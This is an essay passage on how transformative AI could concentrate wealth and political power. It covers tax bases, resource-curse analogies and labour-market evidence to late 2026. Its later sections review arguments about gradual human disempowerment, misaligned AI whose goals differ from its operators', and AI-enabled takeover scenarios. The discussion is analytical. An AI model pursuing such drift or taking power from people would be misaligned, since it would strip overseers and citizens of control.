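Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue. He starts from $60 trillion a year for all the labour in the economy, then imagines a company that replaces a quarter of it, or $15 trillion, and charges a fifth of what people cost. He supposes investors would value this revenue at $30 trillion, about a sixth of what all American households own today. Someone with a 5 per cent stake would have $1.5 trillion.

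Jensen Huang owns nearly 4 per cent of the chipmaker Nvidia, a stake worth $175 billion, according to The Economist's *AI wealth concentration sparks debate over redistribution*. If Nvidia were worth $30 trillion, a 4 per cent stake would be worth $1.2 trillion. But if five companies split the $30 trillion equally, even a 5 per cent stake in one of them would be worth only $300 billion. A company valued at $30 trillion, or 30 times its annual profit, would also have to earn $1 trillion a year. If it kept a third of its revenue as profit, that would take $3 trillion in annual revenue.

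For comparison, Amodei uses John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune was about 2 per cent of American output in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. The same share today would be $600 billion, which implies output of $30 trillion. In January 2026 Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion. His fortune has changed a great deal since then, as The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) and NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) report:

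| Date | Musk's fortune | Share of $30 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2025 | $450 billion | 1.5% |
| January 2026 | $700 billion | 2.3% |
| June 2026, at its peak | $1,450 billion | 4.8% |
| Early October 2026 | $1,040 billion | 3.5% |
| 25 November 2026 | $813 billion | 2.7% |
| 3 December 2026 | over $900 billion | over 3% |

(Output has grown since January, so the later percentages are slightly too high.)

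Musk therefore passed Rockefeller's share around the end of 2025. This is consistent with Krugman's view in July 2025 that Rockefeller had probably been richer (quoted in Stone Center, 2025). Nobody else has matched Rockefeller's 2 per cent. Jeff Bezos, in second place, had $376 billion in mid-November, or about 1.3 per cent.

Musk's fortune alone is a poor measure of how concentrated a society's wealth is. More than 98 per cent of it is in SpaceX and Tesla, and it fell by around 40 per cent within a month of its peak. Better evidence for Amodei's claim about concentration comes from the economist Gabriel Zucman. Krugman, in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, cites Zucman's estimate that the very richest hold a much larger share of wealth now than at the peak of the Gilded Age.

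In Amodei's scenario, output also grows by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, American output would double to $60 trillion in about five years, and a $1.5 trillion fortune would be 2.5 per cent of it. That is a larger share than Rockefeller had but a smaller one than Musk has now. Such fortunes would mean unprecedented concentration only if they grew faster than the economy or if there were many of them.

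Some of the owners may give their money away. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though someone with $1.5 trillion who did the same would still have $300 billion. Donors can also keep control of the money they give by putting it in a foundation, and Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income.

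### What happens to public budgets

Governments rely heavily on taxes on work. In the United States, payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue. Personal income tax brings in about half, and much of that also comes from wages. Capital income generally faces lower rates, in rich countries and across the world. Trammell and Patel think the main reason is that capital can move abroad more easily than people.

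Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of capital income. It collects $26 when workers earn $60 and owners earn $40, but only $24 if those amounts are swapped. Economic growth of about 8 per cent would make up the difference, so a falling labour share need not reduce tax revenue in a fast-growing economy.

In the example, replacing even half of the $20 that workers lost would cost the government another $10, five times the fall in its revenue. The government might also collect less from capital than expected. If owners moved enough of their profits abroad to halve the tax rate they actually paid, revenue would drop to $18, and output would have to grow by 44 per cent to restore it.

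Full automation would make capital easier to move. A factory that needs skilled workers has to be near them, but one run by robots can go almost anywhere. Owners don't have to move existing factories, since they can build new ones in another country. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors earn 5 per cent a year and redirect all new investment to a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as its rival in around a decade, or in less than a year if they earn 100 per cent.

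Even rich owners may owe little tax in a boom. The United States generally taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells, so most of the $441 billion that Musk gained in the year to mid-November created no immediate tax bill. Social Security depends on a payroll tax that applies only to earnings, and only up to an annual limit, so it could run short even while the country was getting richer.

### Countries that own little AI

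A country that imports AI may lose wages without gaining the profits, just like a region that buys its AI from elsewhere, but the country's government may also be unable to tax those profits. If a Kenyan insurer replaces its clerks with AI, the money may leave Kenya, whereas the US federal government can still tax shareholders in California who benefit when an Ohio insurer replaces its clerks.

Countries that export office work are more exposed. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centres and similar jobs, mostly serving foreign companies. A call centre there might earn $10 million a year from an American bank and pay $7 million of it in wages. If the bank switches to an AI system, the Philippines loses the local owner's profit as well as the wages, and the whole $10 million in foreign income that helped pay for imports such as fuel.

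Poor countries could also lose their usual way of catching up. Trammell and Patel say that over the past 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest. The poorer countries had many workers and little equipment, so importing machines and methods raised output quickly. If machines no longer needed workers, a large workforce would stop being an advantage, and countries' relative incomes would depend mainly on how much capital they started with. American households, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, own roughly a third of its household wealth.

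Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf partly because of its oil. But resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A country can fall behind others without becoming poorer. Zambia, which exports copper and has few doctors, might gain a great deal from cheap AI diagnosis, even if most of the profits went to California. The Philippines, which relies on exporting office work, could lose more from falling sales than it gained from cheaper services. Amodei worries about what he calls "geographic inequality", in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy of its own and leaves the rest of the world behind.

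### How competition could limit the profits

Amodei's $3 trillion revenue figure depends on an AI company being able to charge 20 per cent of what people cost for the same work. Competition could make that impossible. AI is already getting cheaper very quickly, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If rivals drove the price down to 4 per cent of the human cost, revenue from the same work would fall to $600 billion. At the same multiple of revenue, the company would be worth $6 trillion and a 5 per cent stake would be worth $300 billion.

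The other $2.4 trillion a year would stay with the customers. Many customers would be companies, so at first their shareholders would benefit. If those companies competed with one another too, they would cut their own prices and the gain would reach households. Trammell and Patel note that this usually happens. The railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them.

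Lower prices can make up for a fairly large fall in pay. Suppose a household earns and spends $50,000 a year, including $10,000 on things that AI makes 90 per cent cheaper, such as tutoring and legal advice. The same purchases now cost $9,000 less, so the household comes out ahead if its income falls by less than 18 per cent. Lower prices don't make up for the loss of a whole salary, because the person still has to pay for things like rent that AI hasn't made cheaper.

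Competition among AI models may also shift profits to whatever remains scarce. Even a free model needs chips and electricity, and the value of Jensen Huang's stake in Nvidia grew 50-fold in seven years while software companies competed for customers. If new factories and power stations eventually made chips and electricity cheaper, the remaining profits would go to owners of land and minerals, because the supply of those is much harder to expand. Competition can limit the fortunes of AI companies, but it can't by itself raise the labour share.

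### What would keep ownership broad

Many people already own shares without thinking of themselves as investors. Only 19 per cent of American families held stocks directly in 2025 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*), but more own them through retirement accounts and funds. About 42 per cent of Americans owned no stocks, directly or indirectly, in 2022. If share prices double, a teacher with $200,000 in shares in a retirement account gains $200,000, while a cleaner with $2,000 gains $2,000. A member of a traditional pension that promises a fixed income gains nothing directly, although the employer can keep that promise more easily.

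Public funds can spread ownership more evenly. Norway invested its oil income in a state fund that now holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, much of it in foreign shares. Norwegians would therefore share in the profits of American AI companies even if Norway never built a model. Few countries have a comparable fund, and those that stand to lose the most exports mostly have little to invest.

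Without such funds, ownership would stay broad only if ordinary households had substantial investments before their wages fell, kept them when they lost their jobs, and earned returns close to those of large investors. Under full automation, returns might be far higher than today. At 20 per cent a year, the poorer half's average wealth of $60,000 would bring in $12,000 a year if it were all in shares, but some of it is in houses.

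Relying on shares also means that households could lose much of what they have invested if AI profits disappoint. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 per cent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent when the internet boom peaked in 2000. Even if AI succeeds, a 22-year-old looking for a first job may be too late to buy many shares in it out of her wages.

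## How people could lose political power along with economic leverage

A household that lives on dividends or public support can be comfortable, but it depends on a government that protects its shares or pays its benefits. Voters can throw out a government that stops doing so, as long as elections still decide who governs. Several writers fear that automation would weaken elections too, because they think democracy rests partly on the need that rulers have for ordinary people. Their argument has four steps:

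1. Rulers and wealthy elites have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. People could strike, leave, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, so this need gave them bargaining power. They used it to win votes, schools and pensions.
3. AI and robots that do the same things more cheaply remove the need.
4. Rights that rested on that bargaining power become insecure, even if they remain in the law.

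Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy can't operate without the population as a whole, and that if this economic leverage disappears, the "implicit social contract of democracy" may stop working. He doesn't argue the point at length, because others already have.

If the argument is right, economic disruption could do damage that outlasts any period of unemployment. People who have lost their income can vote for a government that will restore it, unless they have also lost their political influence, in which case they may have no way to get either back.

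### Workers whom rulers needed but kept powerless

History only partly supports the second step. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, landowners were short of workers. English peasants used the shortage to win higher wages and, in time, freedom from serfdom. But in much of eastern Europe, lords later bound peasants more tightly to the land.

The American South is a harder case for the argument, because the need for labour there gave the powerful a reason to oppress people. Landowners needed Black workers to pick cotton, and for most of a century Southern states stopped most of those workers from voting. By the time Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, machines were picking most of the crop. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that mechanisation made Southern politicians less determined to block federal welfare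 programmes, since planters no longer gained from keeping their workers dependent on them.

Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what others need from them, which became much easier with industrialisation. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that factories brought many workers together in cities, where they could form unions and strike, while states came to rely on taxes from far more of the population. If so, widespread leverage is only about two centuries old, and there is no particular reason to expect it to last.

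People also had leverage because governments needed them as soldiers. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. Soldiers can also change sides. The Russian tsar fell in 1917 after troops in Petrograd joined the crowds that their officers had told them to shoot. AI that replaced only office workers would leave this leverage in place.

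### Why elites gave people the vote

Democratic Audit calls it a puzzle that autocrats ever share power with people whose goals differ from theirs (*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*). In the best-known answer, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a threat of revolution forced western European elites to extend the vote. Elites could have offered money instead, but nobody would have believed the payments would continue.

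Suppose a revolution would make the poor $3 billion a year better off, but they can threaten to revolt in only about one year in ten, when a slump or a lost war has weakened the government. The elite could pay them $10 billion in each of those years but would stop when the danger passed, so the poor would average only $1 billion a year. If they are patient, they would do better to revolt while they can. If the elite gives them the vote, however, they can tax the rich every year. The elite may lose $3 billion a year to those taxes, but it could lose everything in a revolution.

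*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) extends the same reasoning to the welfare state, with Bismarck as the prototype. In the 1880s he gave German workers social insurance while banning the socialist party that was competing for their support. In the paper's model, elites always concede just enough to prevent a revolt, so revolts never happen. This makes the theory hard to test, since a country without revolts might have a strong threat of revolution or none at all.

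There is some evidence that rulers share power when they fear revolution. After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, rulers in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and found that countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution rose.

But the theory doesn't explain every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no revolution was in prospect. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that some members of the British elite favoured reform because a larger electorate would push politicians to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours to a few. The theory's account of payments is also a problem because, according to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states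 had no capacity to redistribute through taxes before they extended the vote. Elites may have avoided building a tax system that others could turn against them.

The larger difficulty in applying Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to AI is that it is about revolt, while Amodei's claim is about work. People without jobs can't strike, but they can still riot and may have more time to do so. Automation would therefore remove the leverage they have as workers but not the leverage they have from the threat of revolt.

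In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho tries to close this gap. He argues that elites would lose less from unrest once production no longer depended on workers, and that AI would make unrest easier to suppress. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China respond to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. In the example above, suppose surveillance makes revolts so likely to fail that attempting one is worth only $500 million a year to the poor. The elite can then keep the peace by paying $5 billion in each dangerous year, and has no reason to share power.

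This makes the argument more convincing but less purely economic. Mass surveillance and robot police belong to Amodei's third danger, the seizure of power. Without them, people who had lost their economic leverage could still threaten a government, so the case for treating job loss as a political catastrophe would be much weaker.

Taking the vote away is also harder than withholding it. The promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is believable only because voting rights are difficult to reverse. A government that wanted to cancel elections would need judges, officials and police to cooperate, so democracy could last long after its original cause had gone.

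### States that live from oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine model their "intelligence curse" on governments that already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than one would expect.

Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime tax payments by $15,000. A government that cared only about its budget would pay for it. If AI pushed wages down so far that the extra tax was only $2,000, the same government would close the school unless voters stopped it or officials felt morally obliged to keep it open. Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to the objection that parents will always want human teachers, since someone would still have to pay those teachers.

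They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries. They suggest tracking the change by watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

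Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. But Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so the pattern across countries may reflect political differences that predate oil.

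Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests resources seemed to help democracy slightly. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the long period hid a change in the 1970s, when governments in many oil-producing countries took the industry over from foreign companies. In the same data, they found that oil had held back democracy since then.

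If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI profits depends on who receives them. They go mostly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, so a government would have to tax them. That could leave the government dependent on a few owners for revenue, in which case it would resemble an oligarchy more than Saudi Arabia, whose government doesn't need to rely on taxpayers.

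The evidence is also mostly about dictatorships that survived, with less about democracies that fell. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. Venezuela is a worrying exception. It had held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down under Hugo Chávez and his successor, though oil was only one of the causes.

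Not all oil states neglect their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of three oil states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income (a little over $8,000 per person in 1995–2014). Each country had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 per 1,000 to 109.

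Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but aren't reassured, because a ruler who pays people out of fear can stop when the fear is gone. They expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that fear. Their argument, like Carvalho's, therefore depends on rulers having these tools of repression.

Norway, with its large public fund and healthy democracy, is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had honest courts, capable officials and a free press before it found oil, and most rich democracies have these now. But most Norwegians of working age have jobs, and the state gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that a good government can handle a windfall, but not that such a government would stay good if it no longer needed its people's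 work.

### Voters who don't work

Pensioners are a better test of that, because most have left work for good. They still have political power. Between 2016 and 2020, the British government froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension every year.

An article in The Political Quarterly describes "grey power" as a constraint on governments in ageing democracies. Older voters want low inflation to protect their pensions, and governments respond by spending too little on things like education and keeping demand too low. If this account is right, people outside the workforce can shape economic policy even against the interests of workers.

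Pensioners may be less selfish than this implies. According to another article in The Political Quarterly, four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. Many of them have grandchildren. If voters support spending on people of other ages, owners of AI might also support spending on people without work, especially if some of them are relatives.

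Pensioners have advantages that a permanently unemployed population might lack. They paid into the system for decades, many own their homes, and workers hope to become pensioners themselves. Someone who has never had a job can't claim to have earned support in the same way. Still, pensioners' political influence is strong evidence against the simple version of the leverage argument, in which people lose their influence when they stop producing. Votes can be enough to preserve that influence, as long as nobody can overturn the result.

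### Carvalho's scenario

Carvalho's essay describes how that protection might fail. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and bases it on three "amplifiers" that could make AI's effects much larger than those of earlier machines.

One way this could happen is through the concentration of economic power. In Carvalho's scenario, governments that want to beat China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and help to finance them. The companies use the cheap money to buy up energy, logistics and other industries until much of the world economy is inside what he calls an "AI black hole". A business that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt itself around AI can't easily refuse a price rise. An AI company could even cut off a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike, though the power to stop work would now belong to owners instead of workers.

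He grants that this depends on AI staying expensive to develop. The release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model, in January 2025 made him less sure that it will, and open-weight models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones. If AI becomes cheap to develop, profits might go to the companies that sell AI applications, which could still become powerful.

People could also lose power if classes stopped depending on each other, which Carvalho thinks could happen however competitive the AI industry is. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes it at nearly every step. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow food on the family's land. There would then be no sales or wages to tax. A feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants,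 and had duties towards them, but this family would need nobody and might stop caring about anyone outside the household.

The family would have to give up a lot to live like this, because a robot factory needs chips, metals and software that no single household can make well. A government could also tax the land and the robots directly if it chose to, but Carvalho argues that the rich might control it by then.

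The last amplifier is a collapse of human skill. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85 per cent of entrants. Results like these may discourage students from learning to program. If many are discouraged, the next group of programmers is weaker, and the same system may beat 95 per cent of them without having improved. Employers then automate more, and even fewer students learn to program.

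Carvalho's own account of the board game Go suggests that people don't always lose a skill when machines surpass them at it. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied the machine's moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting a weakness in it. But people may keep practising a game they love while giving up work such as bookkeeping. Losing skills would matter politically if it left too few people able to judge whether an AI system was running a ministry or a bank in the public's interest.

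In the worst case, elites see no reason to keep everyone else alive. Carvalho says they would have no incentive to pay for a basic income, but they would also have little reason to refuse one if output had grown enough. Giving 340 million Americans $30,000 each would cost about $10 trillion a year, which is a third of a $30 trillion economy but only 3.4 per cent of one ten times as large. Even slightly generous elites might pay that. However, Carvalho expects output to shrink in his scenario, which would make support much less affordable. Drago and Laine add that a state which taxed AI to support its people could fall behind rivals that didn't. That is a serious worry if the tax is large, but less so at 3 or 4 per cent.

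People who lived on such payments might be well off, but they would have no means of insisting on them.

### AI in a country that is already unequal

Ordinary people could lose influence long before machines replaced most of them. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks AI would probably have done limited damage if it had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when wealth was much more equal, taxes on the rich were high and the government enforced competition law. Today a few billionaires have enormous political influence, which has helped bring about low taxes on capital and weak protection for workers, and those policies make the billionaires richer. AI would add to this process, though Krugman allows that it might also provoke a public reaction against oligarchy.

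His mechanism needs rich people who can buy influence, but it doesn't require anyone to become economically useless. Amodei thinks the problem has already begun. AI data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He sees the effects in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's hostility to AI regulation. Lost leverage can't explain either, because workers are still essential to the American economy.

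The extent of money's influence on policy is uncertain. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that American policy followed the wishes of the affluent when they disagreed with the middle class. J. Alexander Branham and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that the two groups agreed on most proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way about 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. That is a modest advantage, but surveys include too few billionaires to measure how much influence they have.

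The economic and political routes could also reinforce each other. Rose Hadshar, whose views Qureshi summarises, thinks gradual changes could concentrate power as dangerously as a coup. People with less money are less able to resist, and AI may also make it harder for them to understand what is going on.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which no people end up with power, unlike the accounts above, in which some do. They argue that people could lose control of the world without any AI system trying to take it, and that the loss could be permanent.

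Their starting point is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and songs and ideologies need people to create them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, there is less to keep these systems from drifting away from what people want. Drift in one system can cause drift in the others. For example, companies run by AI might lobby for rules that suit them while media produced by AI persuades voters that those rules are sensible.

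People could lose political power even if everyone involved acts reasonably at each step. For example, a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better and arrive in minutes. Reading every line causes delays, so officials begin to skim. Ten years later, nobody in the ministry can write a regulation or find the flaw in one, and the minister signs whatever the AI drafts. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the end of such a process, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise to contest a decision.

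*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, takes the opposite view. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax what AI earns. The disagreement is over whether these formal powers would still give people real control.

Kulveit has used the British monarchy to argue that people might keep formal authority over a government but lose control of it. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. One critic answered that British kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's side executed Charles I, its successors drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. That history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by a series of surrenders than a gradual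 loss of power.

### Losing power to AI systems or to a few people

Tom Davidson accepts much of this for ordinary citizens but not for everyone. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from those of the people they work for) or end with a few humans holding power.

His main reason is that someone owns the machines. If wages fall to zero and AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Competition doesn't force them to give up that income. An investor can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily.

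Davidson also thinks the people at the top, a few dozen leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies, would have strong reason to protect themselves. With honest AI advisers, they should see the danger coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if AI does what its developers intend, the loss of power by all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human rulers are often selfish or incompetent.

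Kulveit replied that a few dozen people don't really control a state or a large company, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Citizens would have little influence if a government's AI systems were loyal either to the state as an institution or to the president. In the first case, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. In the second, the country would have moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship.

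One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might give up control knowingly. Someone could accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to their AI. If enough rivals took such bargains, those who refused might not be able to keep up.

Davidson also asked why people would depend more on the state after automation, since it already protects their savings and jobs. Another commenter replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. A population living entirely on dividends would be in the pensioner's position, and a single act of confiscation could ruin it.

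Davidson seems to be right that power is more likely to become concentrated among a few owners than to be lost by everyone. Concentration requires only that owners look after their own interests, whereas everyone loses power only if those owners also fail to protect themselves. The two outcomes might feel similar to most citizens, but they should be classed as different dangers. Rule by a few rich people is the economic concentration that Amodei describes, while a shift of power to AI systems is closer to his first danger, the loss of control over AI, even if it happens through ordinary business decisions.

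### Whether people would resist

These scenarios involve surprisingly little fighting. This is Jedlička's main objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, accuses both of technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

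He argues that in both accounts, every feedback makes the danger worse. Automation weakens workers, which weakens the state's interest in them, which leads to more automation. But people who see this happening can form parties, go on strike or break things, and governments may respond. He doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because countries would respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies.

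He also suggests that fear of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", the point where people's reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect or stop it. He doesn't predict that it would turn out well. A failed uprising might strengthen the people in power, and he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

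Jedlička's objection is a good one against any forecast of a smooth decline, but his historical examples give it less support than it needs. The Luddites and the Swing rioters both lost, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent it, so the disagreement is about whether a revolt could succeed.

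He also mentions the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI. The strike is a good example of resistance, but it worked because the studios couldn't yet make films without the writers. It therefore supports the leverage argument and suggests that workers should make their demands while employers still need them.

Workers may keep their economic leverage until late in automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages peak when machines can already do most tasks, because everything else depends on the remaining human work. Electricians who maintain data centres might then be able to stop a large part of the economy by walking out. But there would be few of them, and they might bargain for themselves rather than for the millions who had already lost their jobs.

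### Whether the loss would be permanent

People have lost political power many times and won it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Disempowered people could still be numerous and prosperous. Delegating decisions to AI doesn't count if people can still change its goals or take the decisions back.

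Losing economic leverage would meet the first condition more easily than the second. Owners can quarrel and appeal to the public for support, as rival elites have often done. Their children may be more generous, and foreign democracies may put pressure on them. Each of these has helped end dictatorships, including some that depended little on their people's work.

In 1978, Iran's government depended on oil revenue and had a large army and a feared secret police. Huge crowds had been demonstrating against the shah for months when oil workers went on strike that autumn and cut off most of the country's production. The shah left the country in January 1979. If the oil fields had run without workers, the government would have had only the crowds to deal with.

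## What the labour market shows up to late 2026

Striking gives workers no leverage once an employer can run without them, but American employers were far from that point in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

That figure makes the labour market look a little healthier than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, wrote that the unemployment rate had fallen for the "wrong" reasons. Job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month since September, but that was probably enough to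 keep unemployment steady because net immigration was close to zero and the workforce is ageing.

One month of job figures is also weak evidence, because statisticians cannot distinguish a change of less than about 122,000 jobs from sampling error (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

Office work showed no sign of a general collapse. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting firms, gained 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which includes software and publishing, lost 33,000 in the three months to October. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 or over was 2.6 per cent.

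Pay looked worse. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November, the slowest growth since May 2021, while prices rose by nearly 4 per cent, so an hour's pay bought about 1 per cent less than a year before. Employers usually raise pay faster when workers are scarce, so slow growth in both pay and the labour force suggests that demand for workers was weak too. Possible reasons include AI, tariffs and uncertainty.

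The labour share probably fell as well. If firms' prices rose by 4 per cent and output per hour rose by 2 per cent, a labour share of 60 per cent would drop to about 58 per cent in a year. The true fall may be smaller, since hourly earnings leave out employers' spending on health insurance, which was rising by 6.4 per cent. Labour's share of American business output was already down to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to official figures, the lowest since records began in 1947, though most of that decline came before ChatGPT was released.

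### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

Many recent graduates say AI is making it harder to find work. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent around 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and got no offers. Unemployment is higher among new graduates than among all workers, but that gap opened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

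The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for over 26 million workers. The paper follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take over.

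Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

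The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and their base pay grew about as fast as other people's. So the people who lost out were mostly those who would otherwise have got a first job, and they are harder to find than laid-off factory workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude to do. In some occupations, users mostly hand over whole tasks, while in others they mostly work through a problem with the model. Young people's employment fell more where users handed over tasks, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of such use, but it didn't fall with more collaborative use. This is some of the best evidence that AI caused the fall, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect one kind of job and not the other.

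Software development is growing as a profession, but its beginners are struggling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows large falls in employment among the youngest developers and growth among those over 34. Berger (2026) notes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that developers' share of all American employment rose over the past year.

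### Interest rates, overhiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have led firms to stop recruiting beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

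| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −17.4% |
| Working from home | −15.2% | −18.5% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1% | −5.9% |
| All three | −8.0% | −5.1% |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap, and excluding technology firms makes little difference. Adjusting for education, however, shrinks the gap by half or more, and in most of these estimates the remainder could be due to chance.

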